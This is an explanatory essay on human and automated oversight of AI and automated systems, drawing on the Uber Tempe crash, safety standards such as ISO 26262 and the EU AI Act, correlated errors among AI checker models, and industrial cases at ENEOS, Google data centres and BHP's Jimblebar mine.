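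The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. It could recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk but had no way to predict that one might cross there. MITRE's account of the crash suggests, incorrectly, that it couldn't recognise them.

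The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take control. By then, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact.

The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the time looking towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

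The operator's lapse reflects a wider problem with human monitoring. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails, and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring such systems.

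Uber had also removed other protections, which made the car depend more heavily on one person's attention. Five months earlier it had gone from two operators per car to one, who then had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

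### Blame and false reassurance

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. But an Arizona prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The operator was charged with negligent homicide, then pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

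In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over how the system behaved. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

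Elish's argument holds even when the operator is at fault, as in Tempe, where the operator chose to watch television at the wheel and an attentive driver could probably have stopped. Punishing one operator doesn't change the dull job the next one will have, and a company that escapes most of the blame has less reason to redesign it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies require. Second, the promise of this oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results.

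An agency that assumes its officials will catch most errors, without measuring how many they catch, can end up using a system it should have rejected. Suppose the agency will accept an average loss of no more than $100 per case. A system that errs on 5% of cases, at $10,000 per error, would lose an average of $500 per case without review, so the agency should reject it. If the agency assumes that officials will catch 90% of the errors, the expected loss falls to $50 and it adopts the system. But if the officials actually catch 40%, the loss is $300, three times the agency's limit.

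Once a system is running, catching 40% of errors is better than catching none, but Green is concerned with the decision to run it. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. This seems right, though the evidence may be hard to get before a system is in use, because reviewers won't yet have had time to become complacent.

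### What helps

Some remedies for automation bias have worked well in experiments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept an answer, such as showing the AI's suggestion only after they have made their own decision. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the AI's answer with an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that goes by user satisfaction may remove those designs. Radiologists in the MASAI trial similarly did a first reading before turning on the AI's marks.

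The best-supported way to help people catch rare errors is to show them errors more often. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The improvement came largely from people being more willing to say that a target was present, so it also brings more false alarms.

A company can plant known errors in a reviewer's normal work. If one case in 1,000 is wrong and the company adds ten planted errors to every 1,000 cases, the reviewer sees about 11 errors instead of one. The company can also use the planted errors to measure the reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who finds 35 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any the reviewer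 misses before they reach a customer.

Less evidence supports the remedies for lost skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. The audits would at least show whether there is a problem. Nobody has yet measured whether the practice preserves skill, and if the AI does improve detection, patients examined without it lose that benefit. The letter also suggests practising in simulation, which would avoid this.

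None of these measures will work unless the supervisor is able to do the job in the first place. Gaube and colleagues set out conditions for this, which come down to four things:

- **Knowledge.** The supervisor can see the relevant information and knows enough about the task and the system's typical failures to interpret it.
- **Time.** They can notice the error, understand it and act before it does harm.
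- **Authority.** They may stop or change the output, and their employer doesn't penalise them for the delay.
- **A usable alternative.** There is something else to do once they say no. A hospital that can no longer schedule patients without its software can't really switch it off.

If one of these is missing, it is safer to assume that supervisors will catch almost no errors, and to reduce the error rate or the harm from failures instead. Gaube and colleagues warn that otherwise oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

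Supervisors may miss errors even when they have the training, time, authority and means to intervene. The Uber operator in Tempe had three weeks' training, a few seconds to act, full authority to take over and a working brake pedal, but she wasn't watching the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. The NTSB considered these changes a start, but gave no measurements of their effect on attention.

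Another of Uber's changes relied less on the driver's attention, and there is better evidence for it. The company changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Volvo had simulated the Tempe crash with this braking on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the driver did nothing. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

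## Combining the conditions in safety engineering and law

With Volvo's emergency braking switched on, Uber's test cars no longer depended entirely on an attentive operator. Engineers often make up for one weak safeguard by strengthening another, and safety standards have rules for when they may do this.

### How a car-safety standard trades one condition for another

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for electrical and electronic systems, engineers grade each hazard on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how hard it would be for the driver, not the car's electronics, to prevent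 the harm.

Together the grades set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. If none of the grades is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Required level |
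| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Injuries less serious | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Dangerous situation rarer | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| Most drivers can recover | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| All three improvements | S2 | E3 | C2 | A |

Lowering any grade by one therefore lowers the required level by one letter, so one condition can compensate for another. Adding the grades roughly multiplies the underlying quantities, because each step in exposure or controllability represents about a factor of ten. For example, C2 means at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, and C1 means at least 99% could.

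The three grades only roughly match low failure cost, constrained context and human oversight. Severity counts injuries but not lost money. Constraining a car's context by keeping it off fast roads can lower exposure, but exposure doesn't measure how often the system goes wrong. Controllability resembles a catch rate, but engineers estimate it for typical drivers before anyone has used the system. The standard deals with malfunctions, but Uber's software in Tempe was working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough.

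A study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, shows how much controllability can matter. The researchers applied the first stage of ISO 26262 to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane, and found five hazards, including steering out of the lane and switching off without warning. The hazards ranged from level B to level D in designs that keep the driver engaged, but all five were level D in designs that allow the driver to stop paying attention. A manufacturer can therefore rely on the driver in place of more rigorous engineering only if the design keeps the driver watching.

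The study also describes a constraint that makes human oversight easier. A lane-centring system may limit its steering torque, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it by hand, but the car may then be unable to follow sharper bends by itself.

Trading one condition for another is riskier when a failure could be catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) scores an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of the probability that it breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. Low-severity violations count as 0.25 and high-severity ones as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation on 1%. Few companies would consider these two agents equally safe. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because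 averaging would hide rare disasters, and treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Aviation similarly has a US target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, however well the aircraft performs otherwise.

### Layers of protection

Industrial plants use several safeguards in a row, called layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose a control failure starts to overfill a tank once every ten years. An alarm sounds, but the operator fails to stop the flow one time in ten. An automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, and so does the wall that should contain a spill. If these failures are independent, a spill escapes about once in a million years.

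Engineers count a safeguard as a separate layer only if it doesn't depend on the other layers or on whatever started the problem. Suppose the tank overfills because its level sensor is stuck, and the alarm uses the same sensor. The alarm never sounds, so the operator provides no protection, and a spill escapes about once in 100,000 years instead.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted, grades automatic safeguards by how rarely they fail when needed. The lowest grade requires a safeguard to fail less than once in every ten times it is needed, and the highest requires less than once in 10,000. Each figure applies to one safeguard, so multiplying the figures gives the chance that several safeguards all fail only if they fail independently.

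A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. If three independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, all three will fail together 1 time in a million. If a common cause defeats all three 1 time in 1,000, joint failure becomes about 1,000 times more likely.

Better safeguards hardly help in this situation. Even if each one failed independently only once in 1,000 times, the common cause would defeat all three as often as before. A fourth safeguard would add almost nothing if the same event defeated it too. Testing the original safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would still fail about once in 100 times, and only about a tenth of those failures would come from the common cause.

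ISO 26262 allows a manufacturer to meet a level D requirement with two components that each meet level B, but only if the manufacturer shows that the components are sufficiently independent.

### Common causes in AI systems

Suppose an AI agent reads a contract, overlooks a cancellation fee and recommends signing. Its summary also omits the fee, so a manager who sees only the summary will find that it supports the recommendation. More time or care won't reveal the mistake unless the manager has access to the contract and a reason to open it. If a manager with the full contract would catch 80% of the agent's errors, but half of those errors can't be detected from the summary, a manager with only the summary would catch about 40%.

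**A checking model trained like the first.** Companies often use one model to check another because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

**joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

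The first term is the joint error rate if the errors are independent, and the second is the overlap beyond that rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and its checker on 5%, and the checker misses an error only when it makes the same mistake.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the model's errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
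| 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 50% |

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured by reading the internal activity of 15 models as they judged true and false claims. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The lower correlation is a reason to choose a checker from another family, though the benefit in the experiment was tiny. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another way of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output.

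Adding more checkers has a similar problem, because their errors can be correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

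The test probably overstates the problem for clearer tasks. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority views. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a practical application in online retail, gave a similar figure. Its 21 judges, many of them the same model with different prompts, amounted to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so correlated checkers can be useful, though much less so than the same number of independent ones.

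A different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models designed to make decisions and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. Better models may not solve it either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike.

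Better models can still be safer overall. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of cases. If two better models each err on 2% with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 1.2%. However, the second model then catches about 39% of the first model's errors instead of 63%.

**A surge of unusual cases.** Escalation works only if staff have time for the cases they receive. Suppose an insurer's system normally escalates 60 claims a day, 20% of its answers on those claims are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. About two errors a day get through. Then a storm brings 300 unusual claims in one day, and the staff can review only 100. If the system pays the rest automatically, about 44 errors get through. A fivefold rise in escalated claims has led to about an 18-fold rise in uncaught errors.

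The storm makes the system's cases harder and overloads its reviewers at the same time, so a catch rate measured on ordinary days is misleading. A power cut in San Francisco caused similar problems for a fleet of driverless taxis and its remote helpers. The insurer could hold unreviewed claims until a reviewer is free, which turns the errors into delays, but a car in traffic can't always wait safely.

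The best protection against safeguards failing from a common cause is to include one that uses different information or works in a different way. Lean's kernel is a good example because it checks proofs by fixed logical rules, not with a language model. For tasks without such a check, a company can give reviewers the original documents, measure how often its checking model misses the first model's errors, and rehearse handling a surge.

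### The EU AI Act

European law combines similar safeguards, but it classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has roughly four categories:

- **Banned uses.** Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems intended to generate intimate images of real people without their consent.
- **High-risk systems.** Some are safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. Others work in sensitive fields, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists as including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.
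- **Systems with transparency duties.** Providers of image generators, for example, must mark the output as artificial.
- **Everything else.** The Act places few specific duties on these systems.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to systems in the sensitive fields from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cars and, since the amendment, machinery mostly fall under their own safety laws instead.

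Article 14, on human oversight, is one of the postponed rules. Its aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" from a high-risk system (quoted in *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

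One provision comes close to requiring independent layers. Before an organisation acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people are less likely than one to overlook a poor match, but they may make the same mistake if both see the same blurred photograph and the same high score.

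The EU AI Act gives providers less room than ISO 26262 does to offset weakness in one condition with strength in another. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements for accuracy, risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and good oversight doesn't make up for poor accuracy. This is sensible when nobody knows how well the overseers will perform. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it doesn't fully answer Ben Green's criticism that governments rely on oversight without evidence that it works.

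The main trade between the conditions comes earlier, when the provider classifies the system. A system in one of the sensitive fields can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Software that sorts job applications by date might be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The provider must document this assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it.

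### Influence and consequence

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, on using AI to produce evidence about drugs and biological products such as vaccines. The draft proposes a seven-step process for showing that a model's output is credible enough for a specific use, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA issues detailed guidance for biopharma industry*. How much evidence a company needs depends on "model risk", which combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequence of getting that decision wrong.

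Suppose a drug manufacturer uses AI to check from photographs that vials contain the right dose. An overfilled vial could kill a patient, so the consequence is high. If the photographs are the only check, the model's influence is high too. If staff also weigh vials from every batch, the model's influence is lower, which lowers the model risk even though the model and the drug are the same. Weighing adds another layer of protection if it would catch the model's errors.

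Kandikatla and Radeljić use a similar scheme, which they adapted from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

They then match each risk level to a form of oversight. For high-risk uses, such as approving bank loans, a person makes the decision and the AI only advises. For medium-high ones, such as predicting which students will struggle, a person approves each output. For low-medium ones, such as scheduling a clinic's appointments, a person watches and intervenes if something looks wrong.

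Human oversight works for loans, but it fails where people are too slow. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a person confirm or control a self-driving car's safety-critical manoeuvres, including collision avoidance. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised the danger too late for a person to confirm a manoeuvre. ISO 26262 handles such cases better because it sets stricter requirements for the car when the driver can't control a hazard.

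### When users and uses change

All these schemes depend on assumptions about how people will use a system, and those assumptions can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Under the AI Act, the provider states what the system is for, so a company might describe a safety-critical system as a convenience feature to avoid the high-risk rules. The European Union partly closed this loophole in July 2026 by specifying that systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation don't count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

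Customers can also find new uses. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider under the law and take on the provider's duties. This puts responsibility on the party that changed the use, but a small firm may not realise that it has changed anything. The original developer normally has to help the new provider, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

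A system's influence can grow even when its official purpose stays the same. If loan officers overrule a system on 15% of applications at first but only 2% a year later, the system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. In either case its influence has grown, and an assessment that treated it as one source of advice among several is out of date. A bank can easily track this by recording how often staff overrule the system, and can investigate why the rate has changed by planting errors and seeing whether staff catch them.

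Older systems are a larger gap. The high-risk rules don't cover a system that was already on the market when they began to apply, unless its design changes significantly. New units of the same model can also stay exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but others have no deadline. The exemption depends on a system's design, but a system can become less accurate without any design change, as Kopanitsa's four hospital models did.

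Regulators respond to such changes mainly by requiring monitoring after release. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform in use, and must report serious incidents. The European Union dropped the idea of a compulsory template for these plans, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly recommend adjusting the amount of human oversight as a system's performance or use changes.

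Monitoring works best when many users report to one place. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, and each hospital uses it 10,000 times a year. A single hospital would have about a 10% chance of a failure in a year, while 100 hospitals together would have about ten failures. But if staff recognise only one failure in five as the system's fault, the provider will hear of about two. That may be enough to prompt an investigation, but the other eight or so would go unreported. For errors that can kill, monitoring can only supplement the safeguards in place before release.

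## Closed industrial sites: a chemical plant, data-centre cooling and mine trucks

On a closed industrial site, one company owns the equipment, decides who may enter, and can change the alarms or the roads to suit a machine. The company can therefore constrain an AI system far more easily than anyone could on a public street. It can also stop the system when something looks wrong, although restarting it may be dangerous.

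### Two valves at a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant purifies it by heating a mixture in a distillation column, which separates substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level, or the quality of the butadiene suffers. The column can run partly on waste heat, which reduces the amount of steam it needs.

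Keeping the level steady while saving steam is hard, especially when rain or snow suddenly changes the air temperature. The plant's standard automatic controls couldn't do it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, day and night.

According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), ENEOS chose this task because it wanted a process that still needed frequent human action and had a clear goal and useful data. It did not change the processes that ordinary controls already handled well.

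The automation company Yokogawa supplied the AI, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. Early attempts are often bad, so nobody would want them on a real column. The companies introduced the system in stages:

1. They built a simulator of the plant, and the AI learned by trial and error there, where a mistake could do no damage.
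2. Engineers checked the trained model against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months the model only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system.
4. The model then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

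If the model made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators had about 17,500 chances during the six-month review to check its output against their own judgement. But when they rejected a strange recommendation, nobody saw what it would have done to the column. A model in direct control also has to respond to the effects of its own mistakes, which operators had previously filtered out. The limits and interlocks therefore still mattered after a long and successful review.

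The AI first controlled the column directly in a trial from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), it ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), and people basically only had to monitor it. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and no product was off-specification.

The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The calls show that the operators were paying attention, but they also suggest that some thought they needed permission to stop the AI, which could have delayed them in an emergency.

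The AI then ran for most of a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material. The company reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level (Yokogawa, 2023), so the saving for the whole plant would be much smaller. By 2026, ENEOS Materials reported more than four years of routine use without a problem caused by the model.

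All these results come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The companies' accounts also seem to disagree about whether the model changed. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the later customer story describes a new, more stable version that started after a shutdown in April 2022. If the model changed, the four-year record covers more than one version.

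The AI is probably reliable here mainly because its context is constrained. It controls two valves on one column, within set limits. Most of its errors would waste steam or spoil some product, and a dangerous one would also have to get past layers of protection that work without the AI. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. In their accounts, the companies don't say how often the limits or alarms were needed, so it is hard to tell how good the model would be without them.

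Human oversight mattered most before the AI took control. Operators still monitor it, and if it is switched off, they have to adjust the valves by hand again. After four years with little practice, they may have become worse at this, a risk Bainbridge warned about in industrial plants generally.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google had moved from recommendations to direct control several years earlier. In 2016, Google and the AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators learned some useful practices from it but found that its recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether the system could save as much energy without operators having to make the changes themselves.

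*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that, by August 2018, was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the AI chose the combination that would use the least energy without breaking its safety constraints. A control system at the data centre checked the chosen actions before carrying them out.

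At that pace the AI makes 288 sets of decisions a day in each data centre. An operator who had to approve each one would do little else, so Google relied mainly on automatic safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions in which the AI has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against one set of constraints in the cloud and another at the data centre |
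| Constant communication | Keeps the AI in the cloud connected to the equipment |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Switches to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during the switch |
| Backup rules | Run the cooling when the AI is off |
| Human override | Lets an operator overrule the AI at any time |

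This resembles the Simplex architecture, with conventional rules as the simple controller that takes over. But the safeguards are not all independent. If both verification layers relied on the same faulty temperature sensor, for example, both could approve a harmful action.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

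Even so, the improvement over past performance rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to the additional data. This is plausible, and one operator said the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water. But Gamble and Gao compared the AI with the data centres' own history, so changes in weather or equipment may also have contributed.

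The 30% refers to the energy needed for a given amount of cooling. If cooling used a fifth of a data centre's electricity, the saving would be 6% of the total.

Google's system is also reliable mainly because its context is constrained, but it can fall back on automatic rules, whereas operators at ENEOS have to take over the valves. A poor cooling decision mainly wastes electricity, as long as the safeguards act before the servers overheat. The 2018 results came only months after launch, so they can't show how well the system works after years of ageing sensors and replaced equipment. The four years at ENEOS are better evidence that a learned controller can last, though in a different kind of plant.

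### Driverless trucks at Jimblebar

A mine is harder to close off than a distillation column because its driverless trucks share roads with water carts, graders and light vehicles that people drive. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. HVIA's *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles* puts the worldwide figure at 3,832 by July 2025.

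The control system reserves a section of road for each truck, and other trucks may not enter it. Vehicles with drivers carry a screen that shows the driverless trucks' positions and planned routes. If one of these vehicles gets in a driverless truck's way, the truck brakes. Staff in a control room assign the trucks their work.

In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), Curtin University researchers Pascoe, McGough and Jansz studied 998 truck incidents at one Western Australian mine between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while the mine was replacing manual trucks with driverless ones. They report that incidents fell from 589 per million driving hours in the first year to 51 in the last, a drop of 91%. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar.

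Automation can't explain most of that drop if the study's other figures are right. Over the whole period, manual trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, so replacing every manual truck at those rates would have cut incidents by only 11%.

The yearly figures are also inconsistent with the overall ones. The study gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole site, but its worst single year had 858. An average can't be higher than the worst year, so the two sets must count incidents or hours differently. The 91% figure is therefore not reliable, although incidents probably fell, since BHP later reported further improvements.

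### Separating the driver from the driving

At Jimblebar, software took over the driving, people left the cabs, and the mine got a new traffic control system, all at the same time. The types of incident give some idea of what each change did.

| Change | Incidents it could prevent | New or remaining problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody in the cab | Most of the 136 injuries on or in manual trucks | People still approach trucks to recover or repair them |
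| Reserved sections of road | The 74 cases of one manual truck failing to give way to another | Other vehicles can still enter a truck's path |
| Software does the driving | Errors from tiredness or distraction | Slides on wet roads and sudden braking for harmless objects |

Injuries made up 24% of the 566 incidents with manual trucks. Without them, the manual rate falls from 968 to about 735 incidents per million hours, which is lower than the driverless rate of 866. By this measure, the driverless trucks' whole advantage came from having nobody on board. The measure is crude because it counts a scraped road divider the same as a serious collision.

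Failures to give way between haul trucks fell to zero under the new traffic control. A mine might get some of this benefit without driverless trucks, since it could also reserve sections of road for human drivers. A fair test would compare driverless and manual trucks under the same traffic system, but the Jimblebar study made no such comparison.

The software couldn't tell tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle, and some trucks slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting an object. Tumbleweed is one of Brooks's examples of the long tail in driving, so closing the site to the public didn't remove the long tail, though it made the consequences of such errors much milder.

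Two accidents in 2018 show how keeping people out of the cab can limit the harm when a mine truck loses control. In May, a driverless truck slid on a wet ramp in a Western Australian mine, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes an accident that August in which a driver lost control of a loaded haul truck on another ramp and died. The causes may have been quite different, but the first accident could not kill a driver because the cab was empty.

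BHP's own figures are more favourable to automation. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* quotes a BHP executive as saying that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's non-autonomous mines. Safe To Work's *BHP declares early wins on back of automation* reports an 80% reduction in heavy-vehicle safety incidents. Comparisons between mines may partly reflect differences in their roads and traffic.

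Pascoe and colleagues found that Jimblebar had recorded a significant share of its driverless-truck incidents as "financial" rather than safety matters, so their first search missed them. That classification makes some sense when a truck is damaged and nobody is hurt. But a company that counts only safety incidents will underestimate how often its trucks make mistakes that could hurt someone in other circumstances.

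### What the regulator's data show

The regulator, WorkSafe WA (2026), reports 5.8 injuries per million hours worked in January to March 2025, down from 6.7 in the previous quarter. These figures cover all mining in Western Australia, including mines without autonomous trucks, so they can't show whether the trucks affected the injury rate. In December 2025, WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) still described traffic management as a critical risk.

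Older records give more detail about the trucks themselves. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined the regulator's summaries of 53 incidents with autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver got into a truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Ten others involved a loss of traction on wet roads. The summaries show where the constraints fail, but they can't show whether driverless trucks are safer than manual ones because they don't include driving hours.

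In one case, a controller directed a truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. A water-cart driver coming the other way didn't know the truck would turn, and the two vehicles collided. The truck was following its map correctly, but the mine had changed the map without making the same change to the road.

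Control-room staff can't be expected to catch all such problems. One controller told Pascoe that each of them looked after 25 trucks on average and that the work was "relentless". Another researcher, Chirgwin, saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. A network fault or a rainstorm can affect many trucks at once, so controllers face surges of work, as an insurer's reviewers do after a storm.

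### A collision in heavy rain

In March 2019, an empty driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction after heavy rain, left its lane and collided with a loaded one. Mining Technology reported that the loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h. Nobody was hurt because both trucks were driverless and no workers were nearby.

The trucks could not detect wet roads, so they depended on people to lower the speed limits. The regulator's director of mine safety said BHP had not lowered them because the rain was unexpected. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's code of practice, suggests stopping work in adverse weather. A mine can follow that advice only if someone notices the weather in time and decides it is bad enough to stop. Controllers may be far from the mine and rely on staff there to report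 road conditions.

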